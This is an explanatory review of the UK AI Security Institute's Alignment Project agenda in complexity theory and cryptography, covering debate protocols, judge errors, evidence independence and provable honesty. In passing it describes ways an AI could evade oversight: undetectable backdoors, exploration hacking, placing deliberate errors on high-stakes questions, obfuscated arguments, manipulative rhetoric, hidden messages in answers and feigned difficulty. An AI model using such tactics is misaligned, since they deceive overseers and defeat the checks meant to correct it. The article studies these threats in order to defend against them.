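# Complexity Theory, Cryptography and Information Theory in the Alignment Project's Research Agenda

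## What the fund asked of theorists, and why

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI also published a research agenda for the fund, organized by academic discipline. Two of its sections, "Computational Complexity Theory" and "Information Theory and Cryptography", are aimed at theoretical computer scientists. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication it takes to solve a problem. Information theory measures how much a message can reveal, and cryptography studies what someone with limited computing power can and cannot find out.

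Many of the open problems in these sections concern *scalable oversight*, ways of judging AI work correctly when it is too hard for a human to judge unaided. A large share come from research on *debate*, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

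### The fund and its grants

The fund opened with just over £15 million, a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer's news report on the launch. By February 2026, new backers including Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, had brought the total to £27 million.

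UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* lists computational complexity theory, information theory and cryptography among the funded topics.

Among the projects AISI describes in its announcement, LawZero's is the closest to the complexity section. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have an award to study information design, which is about who should know what when incentives differ, and what an AI system should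 remember and forget. Their work uses "information" in the economist's sense rather than that of information theory, which studies codes and channels. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two more mathematical projects. Ben Van Roy will model how a training process can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi will lead a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

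The fund's advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, and both argue for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason, as UK AISI quotes it, is that an alignment method "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well, so if exploiting a gap in the safety method scores well, the system will tend to learn to exploit it.

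### From safety cases to open problems

UK AISI explained in 2025 that its alignment team finds research problems by starting from safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. The team sketches a safety case for a method that nobody has yet made work, looks for the places where the argument fails, and restates each gap as a problem that researchers in an existing field would recognise. A complexity theorist can then work on the problem without first mastering all of AI safety. The team thought that the problems already on its list could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

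Its sketch for debate rests on four claims. The first is that training has taught the systems to play the debate game well. The second is that the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well. The third is that their behaviour stays similar once people start to use them, and the fourth is that being correct most of the time is good enough for safety. Most of the complexity section concerns the second claim. The questions about backdoors concern the third. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular trigger input, so a model with one can pass every test and misbehave later.

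The team chose honesty as its first target, partly because much of the harm it fears involves deception and partly because honesty is easier to define than good behaviour in general. It wanted *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training, data or other resources. It wanted these because experiments on today's models may provide too little evidence about much stronger ones, and full formal verification of a neural network may be infeasible.

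Such a guarantee need not specify how much data is enough, and a theorem that holds only with more data than the world contains is of little use. It also does not show that real training reaches the outcome it describes. A model might hold back its best moves so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, points out that proofs that training reaches the intended outcome exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training and then move practice as close to those assumptions as it can, but it does not intend to supply the missing proofs.

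The theorem also permits some errors, because learning theory usually guarantees only a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions may get a thousand of them wrong. Standard theory treats these failures as random draws from the same pool as the questions, but AISI worries that a capable model could choose which questions to get wrong. The guarantee would still hold if all thousand errors fell on questions about whether the next model is safe to release, where they could do far more damage than if they were scattered over recipes and spreadsheets. The team suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer is decisive, but it considers high-stakes use an unsolved problem.

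### Provers, judges and oracles

This example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose an AI system is planning the menu for a large dinner from 300 possible dishes. Every guest has a condition, such as "serve the fish or leave out the nut roast". There are 2³⁰⁰ possible menus, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The AI claims that at least one of them meets every guest's condition.

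The AI is the *prover*, and the person who decides whether to believe it is the *judge* (complexity theorists usually say "verifier"). The judge cannot search through all the menus, since each extra dish doubles the work, but can check a single menu from the prover against each guest's condition. This procedure has *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the judge if the claim is true. It also has *soundness*, meaning that if no menu suits everybody, any menu a dishonest prover offers will fail some guest's condition. The check runs in *polynomial time*, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the logical version of this example, in which the AI supplies true-or-false values that make a formula true.

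Now suppose that the guests never wrote their conditions down, and the only way to learn whether a menu suits someone is to ask. The guests then act as an *oracle*, a black box that answers simple questions. In the theory of debate, the oracle stands for human judgment. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which a program represents a task specified in ordinary language and consults the oracle at certain steps. The oracle may also represent search results or sensor readings. Its replies can vary at random, as people's do, so the guarantees are probabilistic. In the debate protocol the paper examines, a prover with a true claim has a strategy that wins at least two times in three against any opponent. Human answers are slow and expensive, so theorists count questions to the oracle as well as steps of computation.

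If the AI claims instead that *no* menu suits everybody, it has no short proof to hand over. A second debater can refute the claim, if it is false, by producing a menu that works. The contest can also run longer, with the AI choosing the first dish, a hostile supplier the second, the AI the third, and so on through all 300. The question is then whether the AI can always satisfy the guests, whatever the supplier does. Questions of this type are as hard as anything in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE extends far beyond the problems solvable in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

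Judges can nonetheless check claims from that class. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) refers to the 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that a single prover can convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE, where the judge runs in polynomial time and may ask random questions. However, the prover may need an astronomical amount of computation. The 2018 debate paper likewise assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Trained AI systems have limits, and much of the agenda's complexity section follows from taking those limits into account.

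### The eleven themes

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* has nine themes and UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* has two. Backdoors appear in both.

| Section | Theme | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Better debate protocols | Can a protocol still lead to honest answers if the debaters have less computing power? |
| Complexity | Independence of evidence | How can anyone tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent or share one source? |
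| Complexity | Prover-verifier games | On which problems can a weak verifier provably get safe answers from a strong prover it does not trust? |
| Complexity | Small circuits on top of heuristic functions | If people understand a model only as a small circuit that calls opaque subroutines, are backdoors still as hard to detect? |
| Complexity | Provably correct vs provably honest | What formal definition of honesty would be weaker than correctness and still useful? |
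| Complexity | Unexploitable search | When many answers are equally good, can anyone prove that a model chose among them arbitrarily and served no hidden aim? |
| Complexity | Backdoors | Is there a natural class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently but a learner cannot learn efficiently? |
| Complexity | Heuristic arguments | Is it true, in a precise sense, that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason? |
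| Complexity | Moonshots | Are there quite different ways to build advanced AI that credibly reduce the risk? |
| Information and cryptography | Steganography and encoded reasoning | How much hidden information can ordinary-looking text carry? |
| Information and cryptography | Backdoors | Can an attacker plant an undetectable backdoor without the special algebraic structure that the known method needs? |

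The list leans heavily towards debate, which alone has ten sample questions, partly because of who wrote it. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI warns that some topics have more detail because its own people and their collaborators have worked on them, and that readers should not take detail as a sign of importance. In its introduction to the agenda, AISI also says it deliberately favoured areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

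### After the first round

UK AISI at first expected to reopen applications in the summer of 2026. By August, it had said on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

By then several of the people behind the agenda had left. Irving and two members of the alignment team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, founded a non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. They launched the non-profit as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. The funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. A small part of the firm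 money is for grants to outsiders.

Irving's strategy has changed along with his employer. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the AISI team's work as a bet on building up a field of researchers, and Resolution's as a bet more on machines. He gives three reasons to work on theory. First, the big AI companies do hardly any of it, so even a modest effort adds something they lack. Second, theory can describe situations that no experiment can yet reach. Today's models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy decays, so experiments cannot show how a debate with hundreds of exchanges between much stronger systems would go. A mathematician can still write down a model of such a debate and ask whether the honest side wins. Third, theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can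 learn from that signal.

Irving grants that the companies' faith in experiments may turn out to be justified. On automation, though, the evidence has shifted toward his view. Resolution's founders cite AI's disproof in 2026 of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Like the sharper items in the table, this geometry problem has a precise statement and an answer that others can check line by line. AI can now answer well-posed questions of this kind.

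Irving also co-wrote, with Pfau and others, the most careful case for doubt, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that automated alignment research could end in a convincing but wrong verdict that a new model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. It separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. On some fuzzy tasks human judgment is systematically flawed, and an AI system that learns from human approval will make the mistakes its reviewers tend to miss.

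Combining the results is also hard. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is trustworthy. Together they would be strong support if they were independent, but worth little more than one paper if they all relied on the same mistaken picture of how AI agents behave. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine such uncertain and correlated findings. This is a practical case of the agenda's "independence of evidence" problem.

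Experiments so far fit both views. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success in a study of ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, it cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

The agenda has both crisp and fuzzy problems. Finding a class of functions that a defender can protect but a learner cannot learn is close to crisp, because a proof settles it once the definitions are fixed. Deciding which definition of honesty is worth proving a theorem about is much fuzzier, as is deciding whether a theorem's assumptions resemble how companies train their models. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they expect their own proofs to concern toy models that will still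 need experimental tests.

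## Debate protocols with provable guarantees

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems through debate. Two debaters each answer a question and take turns making short statements. Training rewards each debater only for convincing a human judge that it gave the most useful true information.

In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for each destination might fill a book, but the judge sees only a single line of argument, chosen by two opponents who each try to attack the other's weakest point. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

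The theorem in "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a debate whose winner this algorithm can decide from the transcript. If both debaters play optimally, the judge therefore gets the right answer.

Alice and Bob could debate before a judge how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some arithmetic and this one primality test, but the debaters must know all the counts. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about a quadrillion for 100 bits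 and 10³⁰ for 200.

The single-prover theorem IP = PSPACE covers the same problems, but it fails when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment. The 2018 debate result still holds with an oracle, and *How to Avoid Debate* gives this as the reason researchers turned to two debaters.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit an honest one's limited computing power. After testing debate with people arguing over physics questions, Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated argument* in *Debate update* (2020). This is a false argument that is easy to produce but whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

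RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored, provides a simple example of a false argument whose flaw an honest debater cannot locate. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and splits the claim into two subclaims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Each further round splits the range again, and a check at a random place almost never lands on a factor.

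The honest debater also relies on a long argument, a proof that the test works, which a single wrong step would invalidate. The dishonest debater can therefore make the same complaint, that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments, each defended by one debater and said by the other to hide a flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano grant that in this example the honest debater could probably explain why the proof is easier to check than the factoring claim, but they found no similar way to tell the arguments apart in their physics questions.

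They concluded that when debaters are limited, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find any flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. Theorists have since built protocols based on both conditions.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the argument small enough to search. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her computation, including the answers she expects from the human. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In cross-examination, the debaters may also question copies of each other that have not seen the debate, which makes it hard for a debater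 to adjust its story as the debate goes on.

If the computation takes T steps, the debaters need time proportional to about T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human answers regardless of T. Obfuscation fails because Alice has written down every step and Bob has enough compute to check them all.

Because human answers vary, a second version has Alice state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and she leaves one out, saying there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a panel of raters, and Alice loses if their verdicts are too far from 3/4. The size of the panel grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer can change when the raters' probabilities change slightly. For a fragile computation, K can be as large as T, which eliminates the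 saving. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers on the one disputed step. The computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and nobody has proposed running such a panel.

The bigger limitation is that there must be a complete argument of manageable length, in steps that a person could check. For a programmer, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer asks any questions. Recursive debate was attractive because it seemed to avoid this work.

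### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to recursive debate and gives Bob an easier task. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The agenda's questions are based on the June 2025 preprint, which had an error in its main theorem. This account follows the corrected version of 23 July 2026.

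Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is larger the more Bob agrees with her. In each round, she says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob assigns a probability to each subclaim. A random draw using each probability gives that subclaim's answer, and an agreed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the main claim. If the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. Alice then chooses which subclaim to continue with. In the last round, a human answer replaces the random draw.

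Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, since the main claim requires all ten to be true. To make money, Alice has to find a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, his error shrinks to one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth on average.

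An honest Alice faces the opposite danger, that Bob denies a true claim and spreads his lie so thinly over the subclaims that no single probability looks wrong. *Stability* prevents this. If each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims is within δ of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim must be within ρδ of the truth. With ρ = 4, a Bob who is completely wrong about the main claim must, to stay consistent, be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, 1/16 a level down, and 1/1,024 after five levels. The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, so when Bob finally slips, Alice recovers everything she has lost.

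The correction changes which probabilities "within δ" applies to. The first version used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. The revision uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true. Suppose that 99 subclaims are all true, and Bob gives a 99% chance that all are true and a 1% chance that all are false. Each marginal probability is off by only one percentage point. But given that the first subclaim is false, Bob is certain that the second is false too, which is the largest possible error. The old condition applied only when all of Bob's conditional errors were small, so it did not cover this case, and Alice would see the error in only one draw in a hundred.

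In the revised theorem, an honest Alice who can solve her own subclaims and argue stably expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. If she answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to c/ρ^(d+1) plus a margin η. If solvability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε of the questions, then in equilibrium she is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of the questions.

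Bob's strategy needs a large circuit, whose size grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may call on Alice's own abilities. The equilibrium result needs η to be about ε/ρ^(d+1), which adds a factor of ρ^(2d+2) to the circuit size, or about 17 million for ρ = 4 and five levels. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion, so q has to stay small. These bounds supersede those in the June 2025 preprint, which had 2^(2q) in the circuit size, a payoff of about 1/n for an honest Alice and an error rate of 4ε.

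The theorem also shows only that a good Bob exists. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting him against the true answers, which in general take exponential time to obtain, so training would have to find him another way.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) stress that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, a liar still loses, but an honest Alice may lose too. Barnes replied that this leaves the 2020 problem unsolved, which was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because a protocol can always be safe by rejecting both. Irving added in the same discussion that Bob must have access to whatever Alice knows, since a much stronger Alice could hide things from him.

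### Pricing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The protocol relies on *fractional block sensitivity*, which measures how easily a few hidden errors in the subclaims can flip the conclusion. This is the number ρ in the revised definition of stability.

Alice answers each subclaim, and an agreed rule combines her answers into a conclusion. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each sensitive set B has a nonnegative weight w(B), and for each subclaim, the weights of all the sensitive sets containing it must add up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is ρ. Finding ρ is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints.

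Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimum. Here the dual assigns each subclaim i a nonnegative inspection weight t(i) so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight over all subclaims is again ρ.

Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn her majority. Giving each of the 66 an inspection weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, with a total of 66/17, or about 4. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn her majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

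A round of the debate goes as follows.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the agreed rule does not turn her answers into the claim she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program. If the total exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses because her argument is too fragile.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its inspection weight, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round.

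After d rounds the judge puts the last subclaim to the human-judgment oracle, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The proof starts with the case where Alice's current claim is false. Correcting every subclaim she answered wrongly would reverse her conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive set, and their inspection weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are wrong. Alice must then defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, Bob has caught her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

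With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single run has a one in 4⁵ = 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so about 4,700 repetitions catch it 99% of the time. Checking the whole tree would require examining 99⁵ end points, about 9.5 billion. If every level rested on a majority of 50 to 49, the chance per run would be one in 50⁵, or about 312 million. An honest Alice always wins if she can solve the subclaims and find an argument within the limit.

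Honest play is now a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that, given enough repetitions, each does best by following the instructions whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate offered only a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob tailors his to it. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training. Their guarantee also covers each individual question, while the earlier one covered only the average across questions.

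The theorems bound Alice's running time but not Bob's, and solving the dual program may take Bob a lot of computation. The program has a constraint for every sensitive set, and 66 papers have more than two quadrillion subsets of size 17. In a majority vote he can avoid this work, because the papers all play the same role and equal weights are best. For a rule with no such symmetry, the work may grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

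### The lower bound and the judge's share

No protocol can use many fewer than ρ^d questions if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking the oracle. Li and colleagues prove this for trees of subclaims in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. They let Bob and the judge work as a team, see the whole tree in advance and talk to Alice as much as they like, but ask the oracle only m questions. For any such team, there is another set of human answers that reverses whether the conclusion is true but changes the team's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. In the example with ρ = 4, the team needs at least 820 questions to be right 90% of the time.

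The proof treats the oracle as a black box, so some human answers can change while all the others stay the same. The bound does not apply to an oracle with more structure. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single computationally limited prover can convince a judge who asks the oracle just one question. That paper also covers computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction ε of oracle answers are wrong. For these, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε questions. Li and colleagues show that such a computation, treated as one step, has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. They think it implausible that anyone could examine the internal structure of human judgment as one can examine a formula's, though some weaker structure might help.

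*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a circuit with s logic gates, one debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs, which takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

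Confirming a mistake takes 23 bits once Bob has found it. Finding it takes no effort in this model because the debaters are all-powerful. The ρ^d bound counts the questions that Bob and the judge must together ask to find the mistake when Bob lacks such powers. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could cut the judge's share to a single question in their setting too, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree, which has 9.5 billion end points in the example.

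### The agenda's ten debate questions

UK AISI wrote its ten sample questions about debate with the first version of prover-estimator debate in mind. One concerns arguments with an occasional fragile step, such as restating the problem before gathering evidence. The old definition ruled out any step at which errors could grow. The new definition allows such steps, but they reduce Bob's chance of catching a lie. For example, a claim that needs two subclaims to be true has ρ = 2, which halves his chance. Whether accidental mistakes should be penalized less than deliberate ones remains an open question.

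| Question | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone trim the factors in Bob's computing cost, or prove them necessary? | Changed | The revision altered the factors. In the October 2026 protocol, ρ^d is the best possible for black-box judgment. |
| Can counterarguments and cross-examination return without bringing back obfuscation? | Open | Bob can now reject a fragile argument, but he still makes no arguments of his own. |
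| Can Alice manage with less accurate probabilities? | Answered | In the October protocol Bob chooses where to continue, so Alice needs no probabilities. She must still answer the subclaims correctly. |
| Must finding Bob's strategy take exponential time, and is stability defined correctly? | Partly answered | The lower bound supports the new definition. Bob now has explicit instructions, but his linear program may be slow, and the question stands for the older protocol. |
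| Do accidental mistakes require less stability than strategic ones? | Open | The proofs still guard against the worst possible mistakes. |
| Can something like error correction stabilise arguments in ordinary language? | Open | Majority voting does so only when the evidence is independent. |
| Can the debaters manage with less computing power? | Changed | Bob no longer needs probabilities that pass for the truth, but he needs about ρ^d repetitions. |
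| Can a protocol prevent exploration hacking? | Open | The theorems describe good play and not how training reaches it. |
| Can Bob block questions that exploit systematic human error? | Open | These protocols give the human-judgment oracle the last word. |
| Do similar results hold for Bayesian methods of oversight? | Open | None of these protocols is Bayesian. |

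## What the debate theorems assume about judges, evidence and training

Every protocol in the previous section ends with a person's answer to a simple question, which is treated as final. If that answer is wrong, even a perfectly played debate can reach the wrong conclusion. The theorems also rely on assumptions about evidence and training, most of which appear as open problems in UK AISI's agenda.

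### Judges who share a mistake

Taking a majority vote reduces random errors. If each rater has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. But if the question is misleading and each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes an error more likely. Irving discusses such systematic errors in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). To get around them, an argument has to rely on other questions that people answer correctly.

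Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. He then lets Bob choose a rule that flags up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a flagged question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim still holds after Bob's replacements. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

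Bob's rule needs a verdict on every possible question, and there are far too many to write down. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every answer stops him from adapting to the debate, and checking a random sample of questions shows whether he flags too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

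It also matters which questions the fraction ε is measured on. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might steer every debate towards strange questions within that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. One could instead measure errors on the questions that debates reach, but this would require the further assumption that people answer those questions well.

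In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no true answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers. Where they can't, he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little. He admits that this bases the safety margin on what the system can tolerate while still making progress. Dai also worried that if Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question, the relevant questions may be such a tiny share of the total that he can flag them all.

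Debaters can cause systematic errors through style alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one of 68 AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show an effect for any one style. It also used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, which probably makes the effect larger than for an arbitrary rhetorical trick, but training would also select for tricks that work.

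Debate can also correct false beliefs that judges already hold. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Small groups with votes weighted by confidence did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

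The individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with only two possible answers. They judged whole questions rather than the small ones that a recursive debate would leave for a person, so their error rate is not an estimate of ε. It does show how much the theorems depend on breaking questions down.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In runs where the judges were not told to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also found that panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

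### Ten pieces of evidence or one

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra copies add little. Extra evidence also adds little when it comes from the same source. In the earlier example, ten papers address whether a new model is trustworthy. If each paper is twice as likely to appear when the model is trustworthy as when it is not, and the papers are independent, someone who starts with even odds should end up at 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten repeat the result of one test, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%.

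Partly shared errors also make averaging much less useful. If ten estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent estimates. With a thousand estimates, the equivalent number is still just under two.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument, using a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann. But they ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Irving adds that Alice must be able to answer the subclaims herself. Otherwise, one could use algebra to rewrite any problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence, which would be useless because nobody could evaluate it.

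Honest debaters could still confirm a false conclusion under the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues. If the agreed rule is that a claim holds when most papers support it, Bob can test whether they do, but not whether the papers all share a flaw.

UK AISI asks what kind of independence the proofs need, on which topics it holds and how to test for it. The answers may differ between experimental evidence and conceptual argument. UK AISI also asks whether debate itself could establish independence. Alice could add a subclaim that the papers do not share a source, and Bob could dispute it. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, this raises ρ only from about 4 to about 5, because the subclaim adds one more point where a single error would overturn the conclusion. The debate can accommodate this increase, but a person must still be able to recognise independence when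 the debate ends.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because systems that share weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than human researchers do.

### Honesty without correctness

Debate cannot establish an answer to some questions, and people will not know in advance which ones. On those questions, the theorems allow a debate to output anything. UK AISI therefore proposes a weaker goal, provable honesty, under which the debate would return the system's best guess.

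Under the agenda's draft definition, a system is honest if no small computation, even one that can use the debaters' own abilities, can distinguish the system's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Suppose a system makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 200 wrong. If a short program with access to the system's medical knowledge could pick out many of the 200, the system had the means to recognize those errors. If no such program exists, the mistakes are honest. A system that guesses at sums it could easily do would fail this test, because the program could do the sums and compare the answers.

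The definition's margin of error, about ε, could be a loophole. A system that deliberately lies on one question in a thousand would give the program only a 0.1-percentage-point advantage over always guessing "right". If the margin is that large and the definition averages over all questions, the system would pass. AISI raised this concern earlier when it worried that a model could choose where to put its errors.

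UK AISI hopes that aiming for honesty would let debates work with arguments that are less stable and with less computing power, but it leaves open how to define honesty and how to prove the theorem. The October protocol still aims at correctness.

### Correct answers that serve another purpose

Even correct answers can do harm if a task has many of them and the model chooses which to give. A programming task may have thousands of acceptable solutions, a few of which would make a later break-in easier. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. No single choice has to be dangerous, but a model with aims of its own could make thousands of small choices that all serve them. It could also use its choices to leave hidden messages for later.

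One idea in the agenda is to narrow the model's choice of solution with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that is hard to predict. People could require the hash of each answer to equal a particular value. But if one text in a thousand has the right value, the model can reword the solution it wants about a thousand times until one version fits. The restriction would have to apply to the substance of the solution rather than the wording, and nobody has a general way to separate the two. A model might also pretend to find the task difficult so that people leave it more freedom.

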